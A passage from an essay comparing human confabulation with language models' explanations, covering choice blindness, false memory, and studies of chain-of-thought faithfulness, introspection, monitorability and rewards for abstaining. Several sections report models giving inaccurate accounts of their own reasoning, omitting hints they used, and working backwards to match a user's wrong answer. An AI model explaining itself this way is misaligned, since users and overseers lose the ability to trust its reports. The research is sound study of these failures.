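Grassi and colleagues estimate that participants had noticed 135 of the 206 unreported swaps, or about two thirds, and call their evidence conclusive. That total depends heavily on the photographs. With faces, people identified only 29% of unreported swaps, though this was well above the 9% of other choices they wrongly marked as swapped. Faces are easy to forget, so some people may have noticed a swap but been unable to identify it later. Others may have noticed nothing until the researchers told them about the swaps, and only then worked out which choices had changed.

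The pupil measurements don't show whether people noticed the face swaps they didn't report, because pupils also widened at swaps that people neither reported nor identified later. Grassi and colleagues take wider pupils as a sign that people noticed, while an earlier study attributed a similar response to mental effort without awareness. When a live experimenter uses sleight of hand, as in 2005, participants can't blame a computer error and may be more inclined to believe what they see. The 13% figure is therefore best read as the share of swaps that people *reported*, and an unknown number of the rest were real failures to notice.

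### How a language model says it adds

Researchers can compare a language model's explanation with the cause of its answer more directly than a person's, because they can trace and alter the computation that produced the answer. In their 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues looked at how the model adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the size of the total, another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and the two results combined to give 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

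Haiku's explanation is what Nisbett and Wilson's theory would predict, since someone who had never seen inside the model would have guessed the same method. Haiku could learn to reproduce the many descriptions of carrying the 1 in human writing without learning to add that way. Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for describing its own computation correctly.

Swati's defence also applies here. Someone who asks how a model got 95 may want a method they can check, and carrying the 1 works well for that. Haiku's answer correctly justifies the result and is wrong only as a report of what happened inside the model.

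A model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, which developers call a chain of thought. These steps can affect the answer, but other influences can shape the steps. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and added that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4. The cosine is actually about 0.76, so the right answer is 3. The researchers traced the 0.8 back to the user's answer, which showed that the model had worked backwards from 4 to find a cosine that would produce it.

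### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Most tests of written reasoning need no access to a model's internal activity. Researchers add something to a question that should not affect the answer, then check whether it does and whether the reasoning mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 this way. In one version, the right answer in every worked example was option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. These biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 kinds of task. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias. Like the shoppers, the models were influenced by position and gave other reasons for their choices.

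Unlike many later models, those models were not trained to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that had this training. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and examined the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Some hints came from a user, and others were in the question's hidden data or in a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned using the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

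An explanation that leaves out a hint isn't always false. A model that knows a little about a subject may need only a nudge towards one option, and the arguments it writes for that option may also have influenced it. The hints were also easy to use without written steps. In August 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, used harder hints. When a model had to work something out before it could use the hint, its written reasoning nearly always showed the work. Researchers are therefore more likely to find a complicated plan in a model's reasoning than a small bias.

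Arcuschin and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning without planting any hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), they asked models, for example, whether one river is longer than another, and then asked the same question with the rivers reversed. Some models repeatedly answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. By the researchers' criteria, this happened with 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. A model may seldom contradict itself and still leave out a hint when it uses one, so the low rate for Claude is consistent with Chen and colleagues' result.

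*Monitoring Monitorability* (OpenAI, December 2025) tested how well a second model could detect properties of a model's behaviour from its written reasoning. Most leading models could be monitored fairly well but not perfectly, and longer reasoning was generally more informative. Monitorability is a more modest goal than faithfulness, because a monitor can sometimes work out what influenced a model even if the reasoning never mentions it.

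### Can a model report on itself?

Nisbett and Wilson's test of self-awareness works almost unchanged for models. A model's report about itself is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than what an outsider could work out. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on the first one's behaviour to predict the first. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which suggests that it had information the second lacked. The advantage appeared only on simple tasks.

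Song, Hu and Mahowald reached the opposite conclusion in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They asked 21 open models which sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model. These models seem to have had no privileged access to what they had learned, at least about grammar.

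*Self-Interpretability* (2025), by Plunkett and colleagues, comes closest to Nisbett and Bellows's experiment. The researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between options such as flats or holidays, using randomly generated weights for each feature, and then asked the models how much each feature mattered. The models' reports were reasonably accurate, although the training had never stated the weights. The models couldn't have worked out random weights from popular theories about what makes a good flat, so their accuracy is better evidence of self-knowledge than a correct report about intelligence and academic records. Further training the models to report their weights made them more accurate, including about choices that this training hadn't covered. But a model can learn a fact about its own preferences without observing how it makes a particular choice.

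In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey tested whether models can detect their current internal state. He recorded the activity pattern for a concept, added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best. Under the most favourable settings, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It almost never reported an injected thought when he had added nothing.

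Another of his experiments resembles choice blindness. Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model said the word was an accident. If he had also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activity, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it could make up a reason. The model was apparently checking the word against its earlier internal state. This is a real form of self-monitoring, but it led to a false explanation because Lindsey had altered that state.

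These results suggest that at least some models from 2024 and 2025 can introspect, but only in a limited and unreliable way. Lindsey cautions that a model may correctly detect a concept and still invent other details of its report, such as how the thought felt. Anthropic also made the models he studied, so independent replication would be useful.

### Where people and models differ

The shopper who says she chose a stocking for its softness and the model that says it added by carrying the 1 both give an explanation that an outsider would also find likely. An explanation based on general knowledge is right whenever the real cause is the usual one. Shoppers and models also leave out influences that seem too trivial to be reasons, such as the position of an item or an answer.

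But models learn to explain themselves largely from what people have written, so they would probably give human-sounding explanations whatever was going on inside them. Haiku's schoolbook answer is therefore no evidence that its explanation arose in the same way as a shopper's. Predicting how people answer "How did you get that?" would be enough to produce it, without the drive for causal understanding that Coltheart attributes to people.

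The patient and the model also missed the true cause for different reasons. In the shovel case, surgery had cut the main connection between the half of the brain that saw the snow scene and the half that controlled speech. In Haiku, the same network did both the addition and the explanation, so the model could in principle have used its earlier activity to explain its answer. Lindsey's experiment with "bread" suggests that a later Claude model does this at least sometimes. Training might therefore make models' explanations more faithful, as it did in the experiment with random weights.

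It is also harder to tell why a person leaves something out of an explanation than why a model does. Some of Grassi's participants knew that they were looking at the wrong picture and explained it anyway, because they took the swap to be part of the experiment. A model that doesn't mention a hint may likewise carry information about it in its internal activity, but that doesn't mean the model has decided to withhold it. Researchers can investigate by changing that activity and running the same question again, but they can't rerun a shopper's original choice with the stockings rearranged.

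## What false explanations do to speakers and listeners

Suppose a woman knows the answers to 70 out of 100 questions and says "I don't know" to the other 30. Every answer she gives is right. If she guesses at those 30 instead, and one guess in ten is right, she gives 73 right answers and 27 wrong ones. If her guesses sound just like the answers she knows, they add three right answers but make the other 70 less useful, because a listener now has to check those too.

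Bayes' rule, which says how far evidence should change a probability, shows what a listener can learn from how an answer sounds:

odds that she knows, after a fluent answer = odds that she knows, before it × P(fluent if she knows) / P(fluent if she guesses).

The odds start at 70 to 30. If she is always fluent, the fraction at the end is 1 and the odds stay the same, so the listener learns nothing from her fluency. If she hesitates over some of her guesses but never when she knows the answer, her fluency is evidence that she knows it.

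| Share of her guesses that sound fluent | Chance that she knows, given a fluent answer | Chance that a fluent answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 82% | 84% |
| 10% | 96% | 96% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

Most people hesitate over some of their guesses, so fluency is usually some evidence that a speaker knows the answer. Training a language model with reward models like the ones Fein and colleagues tested can remove this clue from its answers, because those reward models give higher scores to unhedged answers even when the answers are wrong.

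An average can also mislead a listener who changes the subject. If the woman knows only 10% of the answers about local history and guesses as before, 19% of her answers will be right. A listener who has learned to trust her on other subjects will hear the same confident tone and expect 73%. Someone who has only asked a chatbot about country capitals may make the same mistake when asking it for an obscure person's birthday.

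### How a guess becomes a memory

Speakers can also come to believe their own guesses. In *Interviewing witnesses* (2001), Maria Zaragoza and colleagues describe two experiments in which adults watched a video and then had to answer questions about things that had not happened in it. The interviewer confirmed some of the invented answers, with words like "Yes, … is the correct answer", and responded to others with a neutral "OK". A week later, participants remembered some of their invented answers as real events, more often when the interviewer had confirmed them.

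Psychologists call this the forced confabulation effect, although the participants knew at first that they were making things up. By the definition used here, they were only guessing at that point, because they had to answer. They began to confabulate later, when they sincerely reported a guess as a memory.

The usual explanation is that people have to work out where a memory came from. Someone who has to say where a man was bleeding may invent and picture a cut on his knee. Later, she remembers the image but not that she made it up. Real memories tend to contain more sights, feelings and surroundings than imagined ones, so she can mistake a vividly imagined detail for something she saw.

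People can come to remember whole events this way. *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2008 study by Quin Chrobak and Zaragoza. Participants watched a film in which a camp counsellor stood up to make an announcement, lost her balance and knocked food off a table. An interviewer told some of them that a prank had caused the fall, and made them say what the prank was, who did it and how. A week later, participants who had been warned about false questions showed no clear sign of believing in the prank. After eight weeks, participants who had invented a prank were more likely than others to report one when they freely recalled the film, even if they had rejected the prank at one week.

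Chrobak and Zaragoza later proposed that people are more likely to remember an invented event as real if it explains something they did see, as the prank explained the counsellor's fall.

Riesthuis and colleagues combined 25 results from 12 studies with 1,387 participants. On average, forcing people to answer increased false memories by 0.61 standard deviations. An effect of that size means that a randomly chosen person from the forced group has about a two-in-three chance of reporting more invented details than one from the comparison group. But the results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a large effect to a reversed one.

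The size of the effect depended heavily on the comparison. The average effect was 1.12 when researchers compared details that people had been forced to invent with details nobody had asked them about. When they compared people who had to answer with people who didn't have to, it was only 0.32, and the data were also consistent with no effect. Part of the larger figure may therefore come from the question itself, since asking what logo was on a suspect's shirt implies that there was one. In two studies that could test this, participants who were free not to answer were also more likely to answer a false question later if they had heard it before.

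In other studies, people who could have said "I don't know" but answered anyway were more likely to repeat their answer later than people who had to answer. But those studies left out participants who had declined to answer, so those who remained probably included many who already thought they had seen a logo. The results therefore don't show that forcing people to answer is safer.

### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

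A false explanation can also make it harder to give up the belief it explains. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave Stanford undergraduates brief case studies of two firefighters, one successful and one not. Each case included the man's supposed answers to a test of whether he preferred risky or cautious choices. The successful firefighter was the risk-taker for half the students and the cautious one for the other half.

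The researchers then told most of the students that the case studies were fictitious. They said they had chosen each student's version at random and didn't know how risk-taking and success were really related. Finally, they asked the students for their own beliefs about firefighters.

In the first experiment, all the students who read the case studies also wrote an explanation of the pattern they saw. Learning that the evidence was fictitious weakened their beliefs so little that the change was not statistically significant.

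In the second experiment, only some students wrote an explanation. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often students expected risky choices from successful firefighters than from unsuccessful ones on five new test questions. Negative figures mean they expected successful firefighters to be more cautious.

| What the students did | Had read about a successful risk-taker | Had read about a successful cautious man | Difference |
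|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned that the cases were fictitious; wrote no explanation | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Wrote an explanation, then learned the truth | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Wrote no explanation, then learned the truth | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

The two versions of the case studies pushed students' beliefs about 81 points apart. After the researchers revealed the truth, 45% of that difference remained among students who had not written an explanation and 84% among those who had.

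These averages come from groups of only ten students. Writing an explanation made a significant difference when the researchers combined all three of their measures, but one of the measures showed no significant difference on its own. In the second experiment, every group that wrote an explanation later learned the truth, so writing may have protected the belief against the truth or only made the belief stronger beforehand.

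The students' beliefs are unlikely to have persisted because they doubted that they had been deceived. When the researchers talked to them afterwards, all of them could describe what they had been told, and none voiced any suspicion that it was untrue. They still thought that the relationship they had read about was the right one. One student doubted that the experiment would work because it would be "impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative", although other students had just been convinced of that.

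The students' explanations show how this could happen. Those who had read about a successful risk-taker often described a brave firefighter saving people from a burning building while a timid one stood by. Those who had read about a successful cautious man often described someone who weighed the dangers before he acted. Both explanations make sense without the two fictitious men.

Anderson and colleagues accept that keeping such a belief can be reasonable. Case studies can make someone think of a real mechanism or recall real evidence, and these remain good reasons after the cases turn out to be fictitious. But chance decided which side of the argument each student considered, and the two groups reached opposite conclusions. A student who had also explained the opposite pattern might have noticed that it was just as easy to explain. In a 1982 follow-up, Anderson found that explaining the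 opposite reduced this kind of persistence.

### When explaining reduces confidence

Explaining can also show people how little they understand. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked students how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked, the students rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the original overestimate the "illusion of explanatory depth".

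The students were more overconfident about some kinds of knowledge than others. Their ratings also fell for natural phenomena such as tides, but fell less for facts such as capital cities and hardly at all for film plots or procedures such as baking biscuits. People find out quickly if they can't name a capital, but they can use a toilet for decades without having to explain how it works. Rozenblit and Keil also suggest that people confuse what they know with what they could work out if the device were in front of them.

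Explaining seems to have had opposite effects in the two studies, probably because the tasks differed. A student can explain why brave men make good firefighters with one short story, and nothing in the task would make the student notice that the story was wrong. Someone writing a step-by-step account of a lock has to get from the key to the moving bolt, so they notice when a step is missing. If this is right, asking people *why* something is true may increase their confidence, while asking *how* it works in detail may reduce it.

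### What readers make of a long answer

A reader who doesn't know whether an answer is right has to judge it by the explanation that comes with it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this. Their 301 participants read questions along with answers and explanations from three language models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o), and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

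The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers. They looked for a calibration gap, where readers' confidence matches the answers' accuracy less well than the model's confidence does, and a discrimination gap, where readers are worse than the model at telling right answers from wrong ones.

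They found both gaps. With the models' ordinary explanations, readers tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how confident they sounded. Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answers, although the answers were no more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, the model had already chosen its answer before it wrote the explanation, so the extra text could not have improved it.

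The overestimate may be partly due to the choice of questions. The researchers wanted an even spread of high and low model confidence, so they used many hard questions, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. People used to asking chatbots easier questions might reasonably have expected better. But the choice of questions can't explain why longer explanations raised readers' confidence, or why readers were worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones. The overestimate and the readers' disadvantage both shrank when the wording of the explanations reflected the models' internal confidence, so the original wording had left out useful information.

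Readers have more reason to trust a long explanation when a person wrote it than when a language model did. Someone who knows nothing about a subject will usually struggle to write three convincing paragraphs about it, so length is some evidence of knowledge. A language model can write them whether or not its answer is right, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1 and the length is little evidence that the answer is right.

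Other kinds of supporting text can make people overconfident too. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true. Some had no help, and others could read retrieved passages, a model's explanation or both. People without help had little confidence in their judgements, but those with help had an average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when they were wrong. Retrieved passages led to more confidence than a model's explanation alone did. People who see an explanation may therefore be overconfident mainly because they have something to support their view.

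Sunnie Kim and colleagues got a similar result with 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Adding explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, both right and wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. A contradiction helps readers because they can notice it without already knowing the answer.

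Newer models answer more questions correctly than those Steyvers and colleagues tested, so users who expect high accuracy will be wrong less often. But higher average accuracy doesn't help them tell which answers are wrong.

### Explanations that fit any outcome

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, argued in 2007 that some explanations are worse than none. In his essay *Fake Explanations*, a physics teacher turns around a square metal plate beside a hot radiator just before the students come in. The students touch the plate and find that the side near the radiator is cooler than the far side. When the teacher asks why, some suggest that it has to do with heat conduction.

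The students would presumably also have said "heat conduction" if the near side had been warmer. Yudkowsky argues that an explanation that fits any outcome equally well predicts nothing. By Bayes' rule, if an explanation makes a warmer near side and a warmer far side equally likely, finding out which side is warmer is not evidence for or against it. But the students may feel they have explained what they saw, and so stop wondering why the far side is warmer.

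In a second essay, *Your Strength as a Rationalist*, Yudkowsky describes making this mistake. Someone in a chatroom said that a friend with chest pains had called an ambulance, but the paramedics had told him it was nothing and left. Yudkowsky thought this was odd, because he believed paramedics had to take such patients to hospital. He then recalled that doctors often stay calm about symptoms that alarm him, and decided the paramedics must have known best. The friend had made the story up, and Yudkowsky concludes that he should have treated his confusion as evidence that the story was false, instead of looking for a reason to believe it.

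The firefighter experiments support part of this argument. Students explained either pattern without difficulty, so being able to explain a pattern was not evidence that it was real. Yet students who had written an explanation held on to their belief in the pattern more firmly than those who had not.

But Yudkowsky's argument can obscure the fact that heat conduction, which the students by the radiator gave as their explanation, rules out some outcomes. It predicts that the side near the radiator should be hotter, and a student who had worked this out would have realised that something was wrong. The students used a good theory as an empty phrase because they didn't ask what it ruled out. They may also have been trying to give the kind of answer that a physics teacher wants.

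It is harder to show that bad explanations end inquiry than to show that they predict nothing. Yudkowsky's two stories illustrate how a bad explanation can end inquiry, but they don't show how often that happens. A false explanation might instead start a discussion that leads to the right one.

### Bortolotti's case for confabulation

Bortolotti makes this argument about people who confabulate when they explain their choices. She acknowledges that confabulation has drawbacks. In one of her examples, a company director hires Tim instead of Arya because of an unconscious bias, but explains, falsely, that Tim was more confident and had more relevant experience. The director is wrong about why she chose Tim, and she now also has two false beliefs about the candidates.

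Bortolotti argues that false explanations can have benefits, partly because people often can't give the true one. A shopper who has never heard of position effects can't say that one influenced her choice of stockings, so without a false reason she would probably give none. Giving a reason also protects her view of herself as competent and consistent, and Bortolotti cites research finding that people who see themselves this way are more persistent and better at planning and solving problems. This may help them achieve their goals, including learning more about the world.

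The second benefit of giving a reason is that other people can discuss and challenge it. Bortolotti considers the objection that "I don't know" would invite more discussion because it leaves the matter open. She replies that it may if listeners think there is still an answer to find, but not if they think the choice was random.

Her evidence for the first benefit is indirect, because it comes from research on people who think well of themselves or see their preferences as consistent. In one study, graduates who played down changes in what they wanted from a job felt better about their prospects and were more likely to get good offers. As she describes it, this research doesn't compare people who confabulate with people who admit that they don't know. People can also feel competent without having a reason for every small choice, such as which stockings to pick.

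The second benefit conflicts with another part of her argument. She imagines Freya, who chooses a nightgown because of its position but says that she chose it for its softness. The nightgown is softer than the other one, so Freya has no false belief about it. Bortolotti considers this confabulation less harmful than the director's and less likely to put listeners off. But listeners are often least likely to correct the confabulations that cause the least trouble in conversation. Anyone who feels the nightgown will agree that it is soft, whereas a colleague could compare the two CVs and find that the director was wrong about Tim's experience.

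The firefighter experiments also suggest that correction may not work well once someone has given a reason. Students were told that all their evidence was fictitious, and few people ever receive feedback that clear. Even so, those who had written explanations changed their minds less than those who had not. In Bortolotti's defence, the researchers discredited the evidence but did not challenge the explanations. A friend who asked whether a cautious firefighter might also succeed could have had more effect.

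A false explanation may also benefit the speaker and harm someone else. The director gets to see herself as a fair judge of candidates, but Arya loses the job and may be told she lacks confidence. Other people at the company may also believe the explanation and so not look for bias.

In *Confabulatory explanations*, an earlier blog post, Bortolotti calls people's ignorance of the true explanation "faultless" when they have no way of finding it. This fits the shopper better than it fits some versions of the director. Bortolotti describes one director who learns about unconscious bias at a workshop but refuses to believe that it affects her. A reader asked how to distinguish excusable ignorance from negligence, and Bortolotti agreed that this would be difficult. She also accepted that when someone's self-image is very far from reality, it may be better to leave some questions unanswered.

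Her case is stronger for people with dementia. She imagines Laura, who retired long ago but says she was at the office this morning, when she was receiving care in hospital. Laura may no longer be able to recall the truth. If she stopped talking about herself for fear of being wrong, she might withdraw from other people and lose the chance to share what she does remember. Her carers know that she wasn't at the office, so her story does them little harm. Telling a new doctor something false about her symptoms could do more harm.

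These benefits to the speaker don't obviously apply to language models. Unless a chatbot has a sense of itself that false explanations help to maintain, the only reason to let it give them would be that they benefit users.

### Stories worth telling

Stammers calls a story resonant if it "strikes a chord" with the teller or the listener by connecting with their other experiences. She argues that people often prefer a resonant explanation to a better-supported one because it helps them make sense of their lives or get on with others.

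Stammers's gentlest example is about her mother, who gave her a woollen jumper because Stammers gets cold easily. Stammers joked that its furry tassels were like built-in cat toys. Later that day, her mother sincerely explained that she had bought it because it had built-in cat toys. They have less to talk about than they used to, but both love animals, and the jumper became a joke they share.

Resonant stories may also help people remember things. Stammers describes a 1979 study in which six-year-olds looked at pictures from a storybook and then described them from memory. When the pictures were out of order, the children tried even harder to make a story out of them, and they best remembered the material that fitted well into the story they had made up. Stammers suggests that confabulated stories might similarly help people with dementia remember information, but she presents this as a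 question for future research.

She also acknowledges that people who look for resonance pay less attention to causes. Her example of Robin shows why this can matter. In one week, he loses his debit card, buys sour milk and fails his driving test. He reads in his horoscope that people born under Aries are due for bad luck, and that their natural confidence will bring them into conflict with level-headed Libras, who often become examiners. Robin likes this explanation because it connects the three events and attributes his failure to his confidence.

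The real causes are an unrepaired tear in Robin's wallet, a delivery that a shop left out in the sun, and too little practice at the test manoeuvres. The horoscope could have accounted for almost any bad week, so it has the fault Yudkowsky describes. It also hides two problems Robin could fix, the tear and the lack of practice.

The jumper story causes no such trouble, because nobody needs to know why Stammers's mother bought it. Even in that story, the pleasure doesn't depend on the false part. Stammers's mother could have said she bought the jumper for warmth and loved the idea of the cat toys, and they would have had the same joke. Robin could also enjoy his horoscope as a story about his week, as long as he mended his wallet and asked the examiner what he had done wrong.

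## Ways of making "I don't know" available, and what they cost

People who are free to say "I don't know" will hold back some right answers along with the wrong ones. Suppose again that a right answer scores 1 point, a blank 0, and an error costs L points. Each error that becomes a blank gains L points, and each right answer that becomes a blank loses one. The freedom to decline therefore raises the score if

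L × (errors avoided) > (right answers lost).

Suppose people who can say "I don't know" avoid four errors for each right answer they lose. If a right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns none, declining raises their total score whenever an error loses more than a quarter of a point. The ratio of errors avoided to right answers lost allows a rough comparison between methods as different as an instruction to a witness and a new way of training a chatbot. It tends to make a method look better when researchers test it on respondents who make many errors, because those respondents have more errors to avoid.

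### Telling people they may decline

In Koriat and Goldsmith's first experiment, some students had to produce their own answers and lost one shekel per error. When they could skip questions, they gave 9 fewer right answers per 100 questions and made about 41 fewer errors, which is more than four errors avoided for each right answer lost. Among students who chose from five options, skipping led to 17 fewer right answers and about 27 fewer errors, which is fewer than two errors avoided for each right answer lost.

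An interviewer usually can't set a penalty for wrong answers and can say only that "I don't know" is an acceptable reply. In Waterman and Blades's 2011 study, such an instruction did not detectably reduce the number of correct answers from the younger children. It can reduce correct answers more among people who are worse at monitoring their own memory, such as the older adults in Sahakyan and Kelley's study.

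An instruction that permits "I don't know" seems to work best for people who have noticed that they don't know but are unsure whether they may say so. It does little for people who feel sure of a wrong answer, as many students did on Koriat and Goldsmith's deceptive questions.

### A treatment for confabulating patients

Patients who confabulate after a brain injury often feel sure of their wrong answers too. Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues tested a three-week treatment on 20 of these patients at a hospital in Granada (*Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, 2017). All 20 had confabulated for at least three months without improving and acted on their confabulations, for example by trying to leave for work.

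In each of nine sessions, patients studied 12 items, such as a picture of a guitar, a news story or a photograph from their own lives. They tried to recall the items immediately and again ten minutes later. After each attempt, the therapist went through every error and showed the original items again, so that the patients had no reason to doubt the correction. The therapist also told them to think before answering, because "not answering is better than guessing".

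Ten patients had the treatment straight away, and ten waited three weeks. The researchers tested both groups before and after those three weeks, without giving any feedback.

| Average per patient | Confabulations | Right answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, before | 30.0 | 22.0 | 26.3 |
| Treated, after | 8.1 | 42.6 | 22.3 |
| Waiting, before | 29.9 | 20.9 | 29.5 |
| Waiting, three weeks later | 35.5 | 22.0 | 19.2 |

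The treated patients' confabulations fell by almost three quarters, and their correct answers nearly doubled. Nine of the ten stopped acting on confabulations, according to relatives and therapists, while all ten patients still waiting for treatment did so every day. Five of the waiting patients later had the treatment, and their confabulations fell to an average of 11.

The patients gave many more right answers but left about as many blanks as before, so greater caution can't explain this improvement. Caution would have turned answers into blanks. The patients had also been free to leave blanks from the start and had often done so. Triviño and colleagues suggest that the patients could still check their memories but seldom did, because they didn't doubt the first idea that came to mind. This is close to Moscovitch's view of what goes wrong. The patients' scores for learning and recalling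 word lists did not improve significantly, although they added fewer wrong words.

The trial can't show how much the instruction contributed, since every patient who heard it also received feedback and practice. The researchers assigned patients to groups by order of arrival at first, and later by whether they lived in the city, rather than at random. The therapist knew who had been treated, and the researchers analysed the first 12 patients' results before deciding to recruit more. They excluded people with dementia or a history of alcohol abuse, so the treatment may not help patients with Korsakoff's syndrome. They retested only five patients months later, and only one of those after 18 months.

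The waiting patients confabulated more at the second test, which Triviño and colleagues take as a sign that leaving patients to confabulate makes them worse. A simpler explanation is that both tests used the same items, which may have felt more familiar the second time and led patients to attempt more answers. Familiarity doesn't explain the treated group's gains, however, because the waiting patients gave hardly any more right answers the second time.

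### Telling a model the score

Developers can tell a language model how a test counts errors and abstentions, as Koriat and Goldsmith told their students. Kalai and colleagues call a test that includes this information an open rubric, and one that doesn't a closed rubric. They compared the two on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, using the check described earlier, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree.

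With the open rubric, each question included the scoring rule. One version told the model that only right answers would earn credit, so it should make its best guess. Others offered partial credit for abstaining, which is equivalent to penalizing errors. The table shows each model's average score without and with the check.

| Model | Closed rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, 1-point penalty |
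|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every score in the first column and raises every score in the other two. A developer who went by open-rubric scores would therefore adopt it.

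Some of this reversal comes from a change in the check. When the rubric told models to guess, the researchers had them choose the better of two conflicting answers instead of abstaining. The penalty also matters more than announcing it. When the researchers deducted a point per error without telling the models, the check still raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28.

The announcement also helps because a model can adapt to it. GPT-5's score without the check rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when it knew about the 1-point penalty. Claude Opus 4.5 adapted in the other direction. It left about a third of the questions unanswered under the closed rubric, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% under a rubric with instructions to guess. If it then answered everything and its other answers stayed much the same, about a quarter of the added answers were right, compared with 55% of those it had given under the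 closed rubric.

The models adapted too little when the penalty for errors was large. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, a model should answer only if its confidence is above 75% and 90%, respectively. All four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the check they all scored below zero, which is worse than leaving every question blank. Although an open rubric can set the confidence threshold, the model still has to estimate whether it meets it.

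Some developers have begun to penalise wrong answers in their own tests. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, where the "net score" adds 1 point for each right answer and subtracts 1 for each wrong one.

### Rewarding "I don't know" in training

A penalty can also go into the reward that a model receives during training. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used three values:

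- +1 for a right answer
- 0 for an abstention
- −1 for a wrong answer

During this training, the model answers each question several times, and an algorithm makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. It calculates each reply's advantage as

(reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer, their rewards are 0 and −1 and their advantages are +1 and −1, so the model becomes more likely to abstain. If it contains one abstention and one right answer, the rewards are 0 and +1, and the model becomes less likely to abstain. Under a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, an abstention and a wrong answer both get −1, so the model learns nothing from comparing them.

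Wei and colleagues trained two small models on one set of factual questions and tested the models on four sets, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Training | Without documents: right / wrong / declined | With documents: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% / 53% / 15% | 38% / 54% / 8% |
| Two-valued reward | 37% / 63% / 0% | 52% / 48% / 0% |
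| Three-valued reward | 31% / 21% / 49% | 44% / 19% / 37% |

The fairest comparison is with the model trained with the two-valued reward, because it had the same kind of practice. Without documents, the model trained with the three-valued reward gave about 6 fewer right answers and about 43 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, so it avoided more than seven errors for each right answer lost. With documents, it avoided nearly four errors for each right answer lost.

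Even after this training, both models answered too often on MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets. They gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones, with or without documents. The researchers' measure subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so a model that declined every question would have scored higher.

The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining. They kept the rewards for right and wrong answers at 1 and −1, so an answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of 2p − 1. If abstaining earns a reward of a, answering has the higher expected reward only when p is above (1 + a)/2. These are Llama's results on the set it was trained on, with documents.

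| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 avoided 7.5 errors per 100 questions and lost only 1.1 right answers. Raising it again avoided another 3.6 errors but lost another 6.1 right answers. As in Koriat and Goldsmith's simulation, extra caution lost more right answers for each error it avoided.

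Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 gives the best balance. That is true if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer earns. If a wrong answer loses more than about 1.7 points, the model with the reward of +0.5 does better. A wrong answer about a drug dose could easily deserve a penalty that large.

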